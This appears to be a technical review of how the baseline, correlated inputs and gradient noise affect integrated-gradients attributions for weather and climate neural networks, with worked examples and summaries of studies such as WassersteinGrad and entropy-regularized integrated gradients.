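When inputs are standardised, a value of zero is the mean. Essafouri and colleagues standardise their inputs and want the average state of the training data as their baseline, so they set the baseline to zero. The result is the same as using the original units with the mean as the baseline, because a change of units doesn't affect integrated gradients if the baseline is converted too.

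A user who accepts the default, "baseline = 0", therefore chooses a baseline without noticing what it represents. The same line of code can mean a world at freezing point, a world at absolute zero or an average world, depending on a preprocessing step that may be in another file. If the software instead rescales each variable to run from 0 to 1, zero means the lowest value in the training data at every grid point at once.

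"The mean" can also be computed in several ways. Some programmers compute one mean per variable for the whole globe. Zero then stands for the same temperature everywhere, and the heatmap will mostly reflect that the tropics are warm and Antarctica is cold. Computing a separate mean for each grid point fixes this but still mixes the seasons. Suppose a place averages 10 °C over the year and 0 °C in January, and it is 3 °C there on a January day. That day is 3 °C warmer than the January mean but 7 °C colder than the annual mean, so in a linear model the two baselines give temperature attributions of opposite sign.

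The training period matters too. For simulations that run from 1850 to 2100, the mean blends the early industrial climate with a much hotter future. A heatmap computed against that mean explains why 2022 differs from a climate that belongs to no particular period. Standardising with this mean may be fine for training, where the only aim is to put the inputs on a similar scale, but that doesn't make it a good baseline for an explanation.

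### Single baselines and what they cost

A climatology computed for each grid point and time of year is probably the best default baseline for weather. The attributions then explain why the forecast differs from the network's prediction for a normal day, which is how forecasters already talk about anomalies. Lucatelli and colleagues use the climatological mean of each field as their baseline. A negative attribution then means that a feature lowered the forecast relative to the output for the average state, so a warm region can have a negative attribution even when the network forecasts high temperatures.

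The main drawback is that no day looks like the average. Averaging thousands of days removes the storms and fronts, and Higgs and colleagues warn that such a state may be a problem for a network trained only on realistic ones. The output at the average state also generally differs from the average output. A place may average 3 mm of rain a day, but a network given a smooth map without any weather systems might predict none. The attributions would then explain the difference from 0 mm, rather than from the 3 mm a reader might assume.

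A **smoothed** copy of the input keeps the season and the large-scale weather and removes only the detail. Koprolin and colleagues use this baseline for the Aurora weather model, with a blur 2.5° wide. It needs no climatology and stays fairly close to the input. But whatever survives the blur gets hardly any attribution, including a heatwave that covers half a continent. The total attribution is also small. In four Alpine test cases spread over the seasons, the blur changed the humidity forecast by less than half a gram per kilogram, while summer air at that height often holds around ten. The heatmap therefore shows how fine structure affected the forecast, but not why the air was humid. Sturmfels and colleagues note the same bias towards fine detail in photographs.

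Higgs and colleagues also suggest using **another ensemble member** or a reference forecast as the baseline. Forecasters often want to know why a storm comes ashore in one member but stays at sea in another, and this baseline suits that question. Both endpoints are realistic, and the two maps share the season and much of the weather. But the answer holds only for that pair. All the other member's peculiarities enter the heatmap with their signs reversed, and a third member would give a different heatmap. If the two forecasts hardly differ, large positive and negative attributions may nearly cancel, and the heatmap will explain only that small difference.

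For classifiers, the usual aim is a **neutral output**, where the network gives every class the same probability. With a thousand classes that probability is close to zero, but with two it is 0.5. If a network distinguishes heavy rain from everything else, a probability near zero is a confident prediction that it won't rain heavily. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) proposes a baseline that lies on the decision boundary and among the training data, and is as close to the input as possible. Its algorithm finds candidates by moving a point towards randomly chosen examples of whichever class has the lower probability, in smaller and smaller steps, until both classes have a probability of 0.5.

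Morasso and colleagues tested such baselines only on synthetic data, where the attributions were all positive, whereas poorly placed baselines gave mixed signs. They regard this as an advantage because it makes the signs easier to interpret. A linear example suggests a serious drawback. Let the score be 2x₁ + x₂, with the boundary at zero. The input (0, 5) has a score of 5, its nearest boundary point is (−2, 4), and the attributions are 4 and 1. The input (2.5, 0) also has a score of 5, and its nearest boundary point is (0.5, −1). Its attributions are again 4 and 1, although its score comes entirely from x₁ and the first input's comes entirely from x₂. In a linear model, the line from the input to the nearest boundary point is always parallel to the gradient, so the attributions are proportional to the squares of the weights, and inputs with the same score get the same attributions whatever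 their feature values.

The baseline can also come from the opposite class. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) does this for networks that detect tumours in microscope slides, using patches from healthy slides as the reference. Among the alternatives, a vector of zeros could fall outside the training data, the average slide leaned towards the more common class, and a random slide might contain a tumour. For a forecast of heavy rain, the equivalent baseline would be a dry day in the same season. Regression has no opposite class, but one can search the archive for a state that produces the output chosen for comparison. To explain a forecast of 38 °C, for instance, one could use a day when the network predicted 30 °C. Many days will qualify, and they won't all give the same heatmap.

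### Averaging over many baselines

If no single baseline is satisfactory, one can use many and average the attributions. Erion and colleagues developed this idea into a method called expected gradients. Instead of one baseline, the user picks a distribution D of baselines, usually the training data:

EGᵢ(x) = average over x′ from D and α from 0 to 1 of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

In practice, the computer draws a random training example and a random point on the line from that example to the input, computes the gradient there, and multiplies it by the input minus the example. It repeats this a few hundred times and averages the results. Since completeness holds for each baseline, the exact averages add up to F(x) minus the average output over D. For climate data, this removes the mismatch described above, because the reference is now the average prediction rather than the prediction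 for an average map.

Averaging over many baselines can reveal an effect that a single mean baseline misses. Suppose electricity demand is (T − 18)² at temperature T, because people use heating on cold days and air conditioning on hot ones. Half the days in the training data are at 8 °C and half at 28 °C, so the mean is 18 °C. On a day at 18 °C, demand is 0. With the mean as the baseline, temperature gets an attribution of 0, since the day matches the baseline. Expected gradients uses the training days themselves as baselines. Demand was 100 on all of them, so temperature gets an attribution of −100, which correctly shows that mild weather lowered demand. Averaging also largely removes the black-pixel problem, because few features have the same value in the input as in every baseline.

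For a linear network, averaging the attributions over several baselines gives the same result as using the mean of those baselines as the only baseline. Either way, the attribution is wᵢ times the difference between xᵢ and the mean of the baselines. Averaging is worth the extra effort only if the network is nonlinear between the input and the baselines, and the temperature network probably isn't nonlinear enough to justify it.

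Sturmfels and colleagues found that expected gradients converges more slowly than integrated gradients for the same number of gradients, because it samples both the baselines and the positions on the lines. It also often gives too much importance to irrelevant background, according to *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023). *FRInGe* (2026) credits the averaging with making attributions less dependent on any one baseline, but the user still has to choose the distribution of baselines.

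That choice can work badly in a warming climate. If D contains every year from 1850 to 2100, the 2022 map is warmer than some baselines and cooler than others, and the attributions partly cancel. An equal mix of just the 1850–1880 and 2070–2100 averages would give a total of −0.65 °C, halfway between 1.3 and −2.6, which is not a difference anyone would ask about. A narrower distribution works better, such as maps from only 1850–1880 but from all 70 training members. Every comparison would then concern warming since that period, and the El Niños of individual members would mostly average out.

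### Whether experiments can pick the best one

The baseline can have a large effect on test scores. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared three baselines on 500 photographs, using a score based on inserting and deleting the pixels with the largest attributions. Integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a black image, 0.272 with the average colour, and 0.304 with a blurred copy.

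But a test that deletes pixels has to replace them with something, and that is another choice of baseline. Sturmfels and colleagues ran such tests on 1,000 photographs. Baselines drawn from the training data or from uniform noise did well, and the blurred baseline did especially well when the test replaced pixels with blurred ones. When they instead removed a box around the centre of the heatmap, all the baselines performed about equally, and only slightly better than random noise. They didn't name a best baseline. A more basic problem is that deletion tests can't show which question to ask, such as whether a climate scientist should compare 2022 with 1850 or with 2100.

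### Is the dependence a flaw?

*Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) suggests that the method may have a fundamental flaw, because it needs a fixed baseline that suits every input and stays close to the data, and such a baseline may not exist. This objection assumes that one baseline has to serve for all inputs, which the method doesn't require. Mamalakis and colleagues, for example, used four baselines for one input.

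They take the opposite view and call the dependence beneficial, since each baseline lets a scientist ask a different question about the same prediction. They make a partial exception for classifiers, where the classes already supply a comparison and one uninformative baseline should be enough. The melanoma example shows that an uninformative baseline can be hard to find even there. Sarpong and Commey reach a similar conclusion for attribution in general. In their view, the method should depend on the baseline, and this is a failure only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or present the result as the one correct attribution.

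This reply is partly convincing, but it depends on users stating their baseline. *Using different XAI baselines to answer different science questions* (2022), a conference abstract on the temperature study, notes that they rarely state or discuss it. Stating it also doesn't help much if someone tries four baselines and publishes the heatmap that looks most like the expected physics. Nor can different questions explain every difference between heatmaps. A researcher who uses the average map for 1850–1880 from member 80 as the baseline is asking the same question about warming as one who uses the map from member 79. If the two baselines give clearly different heatmaps, researchers should report the difference as uncertainty in the answer.

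### Choosing and reporting a baseline

1. Write the question down before computing anything, in the form "why this output rather than that one?" If the second half is hard to fill in, no baseline will help.
2. Choose a state, or a set of states, that represents the second half. Match the season and the region, and use real or simulated data where possible. Specify it in physical units and apply the network's own preprocessing, instead of typing in zero.
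3. Run the network on the baseline. The output should make sense as the second half of the question, and its difference from the prediction should be well above the network's usual error. For the temperature network, 1.3 °C is far above the average test error of 0.068 °C, while 0.3 °C leaves much less room.
4. Plot the input minus the baseline next to the heatmap. Wherever this difference is close to zero, the attribution will usually be close to zero too, and that says little about whether the network uses the region.
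5. Repeat the calculation with a second baseline that expresses the same question, such as another member or a slightly different period, and trust only the features that appear in both heatmaps.
6. Report the baseline, its source and period, and the network's output there. Sarpong and Commey's checklist adds, for an average over many baselines, the distribution and the number of samples.

A caption can state most of this, as in "Contributions to the difference between the network's estimate for member 80 in 2022 (15.4 °C) and its estimate for the same member's average map for 1850–1880 (14.1 °C)."

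## Correlated predictors and unrealistic inputs along the path

Temperatures at neighbouring grid points rise and fall together, and El Niño links the tropical Pacific to places thousands of kilometres away. Such correlations cause two problems for attribution, which people often confuse. First, a network can divide its reliance among correlated grid points in many ways without losing accuracy, so the attribution at any single point may depend partly on chance during training. Second, the line from the baseline to the input can pass through maps that no real atmosphere would produce. Either problem can occur without the other, and most remedies help with only one.

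### Credit that the data cannot divide

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are the temperature anomalies at two neighbouring points, the two are always equal in the data, and the quantity to predict is x₁. A network can then learn

F = x₁ + c(x₁ − x₂)

with any value of c, because the bracket is always zero. No realistic test data could distinguish these networks. Their gradient is (1 + c, −c) everywhere, so from a baseline of (0, 0) to an input of (1, 1), integrated gradients gives 1 + c to x₁ and −c to x₂.

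If c is 0, all the attribution goes to x₁, and if c is −1, it all goes to x₂. If c is 10, the attributions are 11 and −10, and the heatmap shows a strong positive spot beside an almost equally strong negative one. The attributions add up to 1 in every case, so the completeness check passes. Using more steps or a different path doesn't change the attributions, because the gradient is the same everywhere. Shapley values give the same answer because the function is linear.

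This freedom comes from the partial derivatives. The derivative ∂F/∂x₁ is the response to warming one point while its neighbour stays the same, which never happens in the data, so training doesn't constrain it. Unrealistic inputs aren't the cause, because every point on the line has the form (α, α), which fits the data perfectly.

The attributions of 11 and −10 are still correct about the network. If a faulty sensor made x₁ one degree too warm, the prediction of the network with c = 10 would be wrong by 11 degrees. But the attributions are not facts about the atmosphere, and the −10 does not show a cooling influence at the second point.

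In a linear model trained by gradient descent, the random starting weights determine c. Because x₁ and x₂ are equal in every example, each training step changes both weights by the same amount and preserves their difference. If they start at 0.3 and −0.5, they end at 0.9 and 0.1. A penalty on large weights, which is common in training, pulls them towards 0.5 each instead. The heatmap then looks smoother because the penalty has evened out the shares.

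In real data, neighbouring anomalies are never quite identical, so the data contain some information about c. Suppose both anomalies have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.99. A network with c = 0.5 then explains 99.5% of the variance in x₁, although its attributions at (1, 1) are 1.5 and −0.5 instead of 1 and 0. If the target also contains noise with half the standard deviation of the temperature anomalies, an ordinary regression estimates c with a standard error of about 0.35 from 100 examples and 0.035 from 10,000. Annual maps of observations going back to 1880 provide fewer than 150 examples.

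### What happens when the network is retrained

*The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience* (Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies this freedom on maps that resemble real ones. It builds on a benchmark by Mamalakis and colleagues in which the correct attributions are known because the researchers wrote the function that the network learns.

1. They put observed monthly sea surface temperature anomalies on a coarse grid of 18 × 32 cells, kept the 460 ocean cells, and computed the correlation between every pair.
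2. They produced nine correlation matrices of increasing strength by repeatedly mixing in a matrix of ones, with weights rising from 0.1 to 0.9.
3. From each matrix they drew random maps, in sets of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000.
4. They computed a target for each map by adding up 460 functions, one per cell, each made of straight pieces. A cell's own term is its correct attribution.
5. They trained ten networks on each of the 36 data sets, 360 in all. The ten differed only in their random starting weights.
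6. For 100 maps held back from training, they compared each network's attributions with the correct ones and with those of the other networks.

If Krell and colleagues applied their mixing formula as published, two cells that are uncorrelated in the observations have a correlation of 0.10 in the first matrix, 0.50 in the third, 0.94 in the sixth and 0.9996 in the ninth.

They tested input times gradient and a sampled approximation of Shapley values. They left out integrated gradients because it had performed almost identically to input times gradient in the earlier benchmark, so the findings probably apply to integrated gradients too, at least with a baseline of zero.

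With 1,000 training maps, stronger correlation did not lower the average agreement with the correct attributions. Agreement rose at first, probably because more uniform maps made the task easier. But the spread around the average grew, with a sharp jump at the sixth matrix. Some heatmaps then matched the correct answer very well and others poorly, even though the networks' predictions had become more accurate. The study plots these spreads but gives no summary figures. With a million training maps, nearly all the attributions were close to correct at every correlation strength, which is expected if more data determines c more precisely.

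Krell and colleagues then asked whether the spread came from the attribution methods or from the networks. Thirty times per map, they set 50 randomly chosen cells to zero and compared the change in output with the sum of those cells' attributions. The match hardly depended on the strength of the correlation. They concluded that the methods described the networks about as well under strong correlation as under weak, and that the networks had learned different functions.

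That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment's design makes it easier to reach. The target is a sum of separate terms, one per cell, and all path methods give the same attributions for such a function. An attribution method therefore has few chances to fail on a network that learns the target well. Krell and colleagues acknowledge that their results may depend on this form. The experiment is good evidence that correlation leaves credit undetermined, but it provides little evidence about how unrealistic inputs affect attributions when features interact.

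The more closely the ten networks' heatmaps agreed with each other, the closer they were to the correct one, and the relationship was roughly linear. So in practice, where nobody knows the correct attributions, a scientist can retrain the network several times and check which features of the heatmap persist. Agreement can still mislead if all the networks are biased in the same way. With a strong enough penalty on large weights, every network in the two-point example would split the credit equally between the points, although the target was x₁.

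### Maps that never occur

Suppose the baseline is a weather map with a cyclone west of Ireland and the input is a map with an equally deep one over Denmark. Halfway along the straight line between them, every grid point has the average of its two pressures, so the map contains two cyclones, each half as deep. A real cyclone would have crossed Britain on its way to Denmark, but along the straight line the pressure over Britain hardly changes, so Britain gets almost no attribution.

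A simplified version shows how this can distort the result. Let a be the depth of the western cyclone and b the depth of the eastern one, in hectopascals (hPa), and suppose that every training map has only one of them. One network estimates the storm's strength as a + b and another as max(a, b). They agree on every training map because one depth is always zero.

Both networks output 40 at the baseline (40, 0) and at the input (0, 40), so each network's attributions must sum to zero. The first network's attributions are −40 and 40. The second network's output depends only on the deeper cyclone, which is the western one for the first half of the line from baseline to input and the eastern one for the second half, so its attributions are −20 and 20. The heatmaps differ by a factor of two because the line passes through maps with two cyclones, where the training data did not constrain the networks'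 outputs.

### Whether correlation makes this unavoidable

Higgs and colleagues conclude that, when inputs are correlated, both Shapley values and integrated gradients evaluate the model on unrealistic states "by construction". They advise against using either method unmodified on strongly correlated, high-dimensional inputs. Earlier in the paper, they write more cautiously that the path "may traverse" regions without physical meaning.

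The stronger wording is fair for the usual form of Shapley values, because switching one of two equal points before the other produces (1, 0), which never occurs. In this example, the integrated gradients path contains only states that occur.

More generally, a straight line preserves any linear relation that holds at both of its ends, however strongly the predictors are correlated. If a valley is 5 °C warmer than a nearby mountain in both the baseline and the input, it is 5 °C warmer at every point between them. A baseline of zeros breaks this relation because it gives both places the same temperature, so the points along the path break it too. The average map satisfies any linear relation that holds in every map being averaged.

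The maps in the experiment by Krell and colleagues have only linear relations of this kind. A map halfway between the all-zero map and one of these is still unusual, because all its patterns of variation are at half strength at once, but the same would be true of a map with 460 independent cells.

The straight line from the baseline to the input leaves the realistic states when they form a curved set. For example, the amount of water vapour that air can hold grows faster and faster with temperature. If the air is saturated at 0 °C in the baseline and at 30 °C in the input, the midpoint is air at 15 °C with the average of the two vapour pressures, which is a relative humidity of about 142%. Pressure maps of a cyclone at different positions also form a curved set, since averaging two of them doesn't give a map of the cyclone at a position in between. A correlation coefficient doesn't reveal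 whether the set is curved, because temperature and vapour pressure are strongly correlated even along the saturation curve.

The warning from Higgs and colleagues is therefore well founded for forecasts of storms, fronts and rain. It applies less to annual mean temperature maps, which average out individual weather systems and differ mostly by broad patterns of warming that can be added together.

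The evidence they cite doesn't establish the stronger claim. One source, *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, by Zhang and colleagues, argues that the choice of path matters and that images with some features replaced often look unnatural. It doesn't show that straight lines must leave the data, and the path it recommends is itself straight in the ideal case. Higgs and colleagues also concede that nobody has measured the distortion in realistic models, and cite an experiment by Krell and colleagues as an early sign that it is significant. But Krell and colleagues traced the spread to differences between networks. One of the two methods they used, input times gradient, runs the network only on the actual input, so it can't have involved an unrealistic one.

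### Grouping correlated features

In the two-point example, the attributions add up to 1 whatever c is, so the simplest remedy is to report the sum for the pair. Krell and colleagues summed attributions over square blocks of cells, from 2 × 2 up to 8 × 8, for four of their ten networks. Going from single cells to 2 × 2 blocks substantially increased agreement with the correct attributions. The networks had apparently differed mainly in which of a few neighbouring cells they relied on.

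Shapley values computed for whole blocks were almost the same as the summed values of their single cells. With integrated gradients, the two are always identical, because the straight-line path moves all the cells of a block together.

Grouping loses detail, especially on a coarse grid. A 2 × 2 block in this experiment spans about 20 degrees of latitude, so a finer grid would need many more cells per block. Blocks also don't help when the correlated points are far apart. If x₁ is in the tropical Pacific and x₂ is in Alaska, c remains as free as before. Adding up integrated gradients also doesn't remove unrealistic inputs, because the path stays the same.

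The choice of groups can matter more than expected. Krell, Kamangir and colleagues (2023), in *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models*, examined FogNet, a network that predicts fog a day ahead at an airport on the Texas coast. Its input is a stack of 384 small maps, each 32 × 32 cells, showing different variables, heights and times. They measured a feature's importance by replacing its values with values from other days and recording how much the forecasts worsened. They did this for small patches within a map, for whole maps, and for five groups of physically related maps. They then added up the finer results to compare them with the group results.

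One group, which includes surface moisture, visibility and vertical air motion, was the most important of the five when the researchers summed importance over patches or maps, but the least important when they disrupted whole groups. Another group, with temperature and humidity at different heights, had almost no importance at the patch scale but a substantial role when disrupted as a whole. A physical explanation is that fog often forms when the air gets warmer with height, and that pattern is visible only across several levels, so disrupting one patch at one level removes very little information.

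Krell and colleagues recommend comparing several groupings, since each one tests something different about the network. The finest grouping, which divided the maps into patches, was the least reliable. Across three repetitions of 80 hours each, it ranked the maps fairly consistently, but the locations of the important patches varied. When the researchers retrained FogNet without each group in turn, its performance fell by fairly similar amounts, which suggests that the remaining groups could partly replace the missing one.

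Integrated gradients can't produce this kind of reversal as long as the user adds up signed values, which makes the results easier to report. But the user also loses evidence about what the network learned. For FogNet, the disagreement between scales suggested that the network had learned to use the whole vertical profile.

Some researchers remove correlated predictors before training instead. Higgs and colleagues describe a study of monsoon low-pressure systems that dropped predictors until no pair had a correlation of 0.5 or more. This can work for a table of a few dozen variables, but on a map it would delete most of the grid and the spatial patterns the network is supposed to learn.

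### Realistic baselines

Higgs and colleagues also recommend choosing a realistic state as the baseline, such as an observed day with similar large-scale conditions. The similarity matters more than the realism, because the path between two realistic states can still pass through unrealistic ones, as it does in the cyclone example.

A nearby baseline helps because a shorter line strays less from a curved set. If the endpoints are saturated air at 10 °C and 20 °C instead of 0 °C and 30 °C, the relative humidity at the midpoint is about 105% instead of 142%. The temperature difference is a third as large, but the excess humidity is about a ninth as large, because the line's departure from a smooth curve shrinks roughly with the square of the distance between the endpoints.

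With a nearby baseline, as with a smoothed one, the attributions can explain why this cyclone produced a little more rain than a similar one, but not why it rained at all. As the baseline approaches the input, integrated gradients becomes the gradient at the input multiplied by the small difference between the input and the baseline, so it has the same weaknesses as gradient maps. A nearby baseline also leaves c undetermined.

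### Paths that follow the data

Another option is to keep both endpoints and bend the path. In the cyclone example, the western cyclone can fill in completely before the eastern one forms, so the path goes from (40, 0) to (0, 0) and then to (0, 40). No state on this path has two cyclones, and both networks now get attributions of −40 and 40.

The disagreement disappears because each leg of the path changes only one feature, and the data determine how the networks respond to that change. When correlated features change together, no choice of path determines how to divide the attribution between them. For example, F = x₁ + c(x₁ − x₂) equals x₁ whenever x₁ = x₂, whatever the value of c, but every path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives attributions of 1 + c to x₁ and −c to x₂.

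If the baseline is an earlier moment in the same spell of weather, one can integrate along the archive's hourly maps, a fairly realistic path on which the cyclone travels from Ireland to Denmark. Completeness still holds, but pressure over Britain falls and rises again on the way, so the path is no longer monotone. A grid point in Britain can then get a non-zero attribution even though its pressure is the same in the baseline and the input. Such an attribution is hard to interpret as a contribution to the difference between the two maps, though it may be a reasonable account of a moving storm.

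Researchers have proposed more general alternatives, mostly for photographs. According to *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, guided paths change the interpolation to reduce visual noise rather than to keep the inputs realistic. Other methods look for the shortest path in a geometry learned from the data or derived from the network being explained. If the path is derived from the network, the method no longer satisfies linearity, because two networks and their average may each have a different path.

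*From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* avoids that by choosing the path without reference to the network's gradients. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a separate generative model that gradually turns random noise into realistic images.
2. Run this model backwards from the input to find the noise it would have come from, and use that as the baseline.
3. Run the model forwards again, and add up the explained network's gradients along the way.

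The intermediate images are partly noise, and the researchers do not claim that they are realistic. The learned paths were also nearly straight, 2.3% longer than a straight line on one image data set and 1.1% longer on another. In a test that deletes the pixels with the largest attributions, where lower scores are better, the method scored 0.456 on the first data set and ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.670, but the standard deviations were close to 1. Ordinary integrated gradients did about as well as the learned path when it started from the baseline found in step 2, so any benefit seems to come mostly from the baseline.

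The generative model also adds variation to the attributions. Attributions from different random seeds had an average rank correlation of 0.66, which rose to 0.88 after a second round of training. For weather, researchers would first have to train a good generative model of the atmosphere, then account for its errors as well as those of the network being explained.

### Keeping only realistic directions

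None of these paths removes c, because c comes from the part of the gradient that measures the network's response to changes that never occur. A more direct approach is to discard that part. At any realistic state, some small changes lead to other realistic states, such as warming both neighbouring points equally or moving a cyclone slightly east. The directions of these changes make up the tangent space. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) tests whether attributions are more structured and explanatory the more closely they align with the tangent space.

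In the two-point example, the only realistic direction is (1, 1). Projecting the gradient (1 + c, −c) onto it gives (½, ½) for every c, so the points get attributions of ½ each, which still sum to 1. In general, projection leaves the total unchanged if the path moves only in realistic directions, because the discarded part of the gradient is at right angles to the path and contributes nothing to the change in output.

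The projection makes the heatmap stable by ignoring a real property of the network. A network with c = 10 looks the same as one with c = 0, although a faulty sensor would cause large errors in the first. The equal split is also a convention that depends on the units. If we convert the second point's anomalies to Fahrenheit, the realistic direction becomes (1, 1.8), and the same calculation gives the first point 24% of the credit and the second 76%. Projected attributions therefore lose affine scale invariance, one of the axioms that helped to single out integrated gradients. This matters little when all the inputs are temperatures in the same unit, but a network that takes both wind and humidity has no natural common scale for them.

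The user must also estimate the realistic directions. For linear relations, the leading patterns of variation in the data are enough, and the user must decide how many to keep. For a curved set, the directions change from state to state, so estimating them again requires a generative model or something like it.

One can also leave the gradient unchanged and search for a baseline that aligns the attributions with the realistic directions. With c = 1 and an input of (1, 1), the baseline (0.5, 2) gives attributions of 1 and 1, which are perfectly aligned. But in that baseline the second point is 1.5 degrees warmer than its neighbour, and no baseline with equal temperatures would give aligned attributions.

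## Noisy and unstable attributions, and what they cannot prove

A good network gives nearly the same forecast for two weather maps that differ only by measurement error. But its gradients on the two maps can still be very different, and every path method computes its attributions from gradients.

### Gradients that resemble noise

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied networks with one input, one output, 200 ReLU units per layer and random weights. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually from one input to the next, like a random walk. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, so the gradient at one input barely helped predict the gradient at the next.

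The gradient is a sum over all routes through the network, and a route contributes only if every unit along it is active. For two typical inputs, about half the units in a layer are active for each, and a quarter are active for both. Each extra layer therefore halves the share of routes that the two inputs have in common, so the correlation between their gradients is 1/2ᴸ after L layers, or about 0.001 after ten. In residual networks, which add each layer's input to its output, the correlation falls much more slowly, roughly as 1/√L with the usual normalisation.

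This analysis covers plain gradients in untrained networks, not integrated gradients, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease as a network learns. Shattering increases with depth, so the temperature network, which has only two hidden layers, should show little of it.

### What averaging along a line leaves in

Integrated gradients averages many gradients, which should cancel some of the noise. With a single feature it cancels nearly all of it, because the attribution has to equal the change in output, and small ripples barely affect that. With several features, completeness fixes only the sum. Take a function with a tiny ripple:

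F = (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 0.001 × sin(1000(x₁ − x₂))

The ripple never changes the output by more than 0.001. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), x₁ − x₂ is zero, so the gradient is (1.5, −0.5) throughout and the attributions are 1.5 and −0.5. If x₁ at the endpoint rises to 1.003, the output increases by less than 0.002, but the attributions become 0.55 and 0.45. Taking more integration steps doesn't help, since both results are exact. The ripple changes the gradient by the same amount at every point on the first line, so averaging along that line doesn't remove its effect.

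In the previous section, retraining a network could change how it divided credit between two correlated points; here, the division changes between inputs to the same network. Myana and colleagues also say that the averaging along the path is incomplete and leaves substantial noise in the heatmaps.

### Averaging over noisy copies of the input

The standard remedy, a 2017 method called SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the input N times and averages the gradients:

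SG(x) = (1/N) Σₖ ∇F(x + εₖ)

Each εₖ contains independent noise with standard deviation σ for every feature. In the ripple example, σ = 0.002 is enough to change the average gradient at (1, 1) from (1.5, −0.5) to about (0.52, 0.48).

With enough samples, the result is the gradient of a blurred version of F, whose value at x is the average of F over the noisy copies. Blurring removes any detail narrower than the noise, whether or not it matters. For the ReLU with its threshold at 10, the gradient at an input of 9.5 is 0, but with σ = 1 the average gradient is 0.31, because 31% of the noisy copies cross the threshold. A heatmap would show a response that the network doesn't have at the actual input. A larger σ gives a cleaner map but more errors of this kind. Essafouri and colleagues cite evidence that the maps can change drastically with σ. Independent noise at every grid point also produces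 weather maps unlike any in the training data.

Computing integrated gradients for each noisy copy and averaging the results combines the two kinds of averaging. The averaged attributions add up to the blurred function's output minus the output at the baseline, which is generally not F(x) − F(x′). Myana and colleagues tried this on six image classifiers, comparing ten noisy copies of 20 steps each with one clean line of 200 steps, so that both methods used 200 gradients. The combined method reduced the largest shift in the attributions when they perturbed a photograph by a factor of 1.6 to 3.5. But relative to the size of the attributions, the shift fell for only three of the six networks, so part of the improvement probably came from attributions that were smaller overall.

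### When the features move

Averaging over noisy copies works well if noise changes the value of the gradient at each place. Essafouri and colleagues argue that in weather networks it also moves features of the gradient map to other locations. They tested this on a network that forecasts the weather over France in hourly steps on a 2.5-kilometre grid. For 100 cases of heavy rain around Paris in 2023, they added noise to the west–east wind at 250 hPa, roughly ten kilometres up, and tracked the location of the largest absolute gradient. It moved by up to about 32 km for a one-step forecast and 115 km for a five-step forecast, while the relative prediction error stayed below 1.5% for both forecasts.

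The noise had little effect on the forecast, but in the standard setting its standard deviation at every grid point was 20% of the wind field's full range. The peak's location is also an unstable measure, because the peak is a single grid cell. If a map has several peaks of similar height, a slight change can make a distant one the highest although nothing has moved. The centre of mass of the whole map is steadier, and it moved by 10–15 km on average at noise levels that worsened the forecast by less than 1%.

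Essafouri and colleagues also calculated how to rearrange the clean map into a noisy one with the least movement, and found that attribution moved from some places to neighboring ones. But this calculation treats every difference between two maps as movement, so it would show movement even if the noise had changed only the sizes of the attributions.

They suggest two mechanisms. A max-pooling layer keeps the largest value in each small window, and the gradient flows back only to that value's position. If noise makes a neighbouring value the largest, the gradient moves there. In attention layers, noise can change which positions exchange information. The network they tested shrinks its maps with strided convolutions instead of max pooling, so of the two, only attention could explain the movement they measured.

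Moving features are a problem for pointwise averages. Suppose three noisy copies place the same peak at 0, 40 and 80 km along a line. Averaging point by point gives three peaks, each a third as high, where every copy had one. *WassersteinGrad*, the method that Essafouri and colleagues proposed in April 2026, would give a single peak at 40 km:

1. Compute the gradient map for each of 20 noisy copies.
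2. Take absolute values and divide by their total, so that every map sums to 1, like equal piles of sand spread over the grid.
3. Find the map that takes the least total work to rearrange into the 20 maps, where moving sand costs its amount times the square of the distance.

The map in step 3 is called a Wasserstein barycentre. The software computes a slightly blurred approximation of it, because the exact calculation is too slow on a large grid.

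The result has no signs and always sums to 1, however much the forecast differed from its value at a baseline. A variant multiplies it by the original gradient to restore the signs, but neither version satisfies completeness. The averaging can also produce a peak where no copy had one. If half the copies peak over Brittany and the other half over the Alps, the barycentre peaks over central France. In a test that masked the highest-ranked grid points of the five-step forecasts, WassersteinGrad scored 0.762, SmoothGrad 0.757 and integrated gradients 0.739, with standard errors of about 0.017, so the test hardly separates them.

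All the measurements of movement used plain gradients. Integrated gradients appeared only in the comparisons of test scores and running times, so the measurements don't show whether it smears moving features too. It might, because it averages gradients point by point along the line, and the important region may shift as the map changes from climatology to the actual weather.

### Entropy-regularized integrated gradients

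Instead of averaging over more inputs, one can limit how much a spike in the gradient affects the attribution. At each small step along the line, the output changes by some amount, and integrated gradients splits this change in proportion to each feature's gradient times its own movement. A spike goes straight into the attribution. Myana and colleagues proposed a different split in November 2026. If gᵢ is the gradient for feature i at a point on the line, the feature's share of the change there is

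wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

and its attribution is the sum, over all steps, of wᵢ times the change in output. The shares are positive and add up to 1. They are the most even shares possible for a given weighted average of the squared gradients, which is where the "entropy" in the name comes from. The parameter τ sets how even they are. A very large τ gives every feature the same share, and a very small one gives everything to the feature with the largest gradient. Myana and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 1,000 and settled on 3.

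They also prove a limit on how far the attributions can move. Let the output change by at most L per unit of distance and the gradient by at most K, and let D be the distance from the baseline to the input. If the input shifts by a small distance η, the attributions shift by at most about

(L + KD/2) × η + L²KD/(2τ) × η

The first term comes from the change in the output along the line, and the second from the change in the shares. Doubling τ halves the second term and doesn't change the first. L and K are generally too hard to compute for deep networks, so the formula doesn't give a usable number. For ReLU networks, whose gradients change abruptly, the proof covers only a smoothed version.

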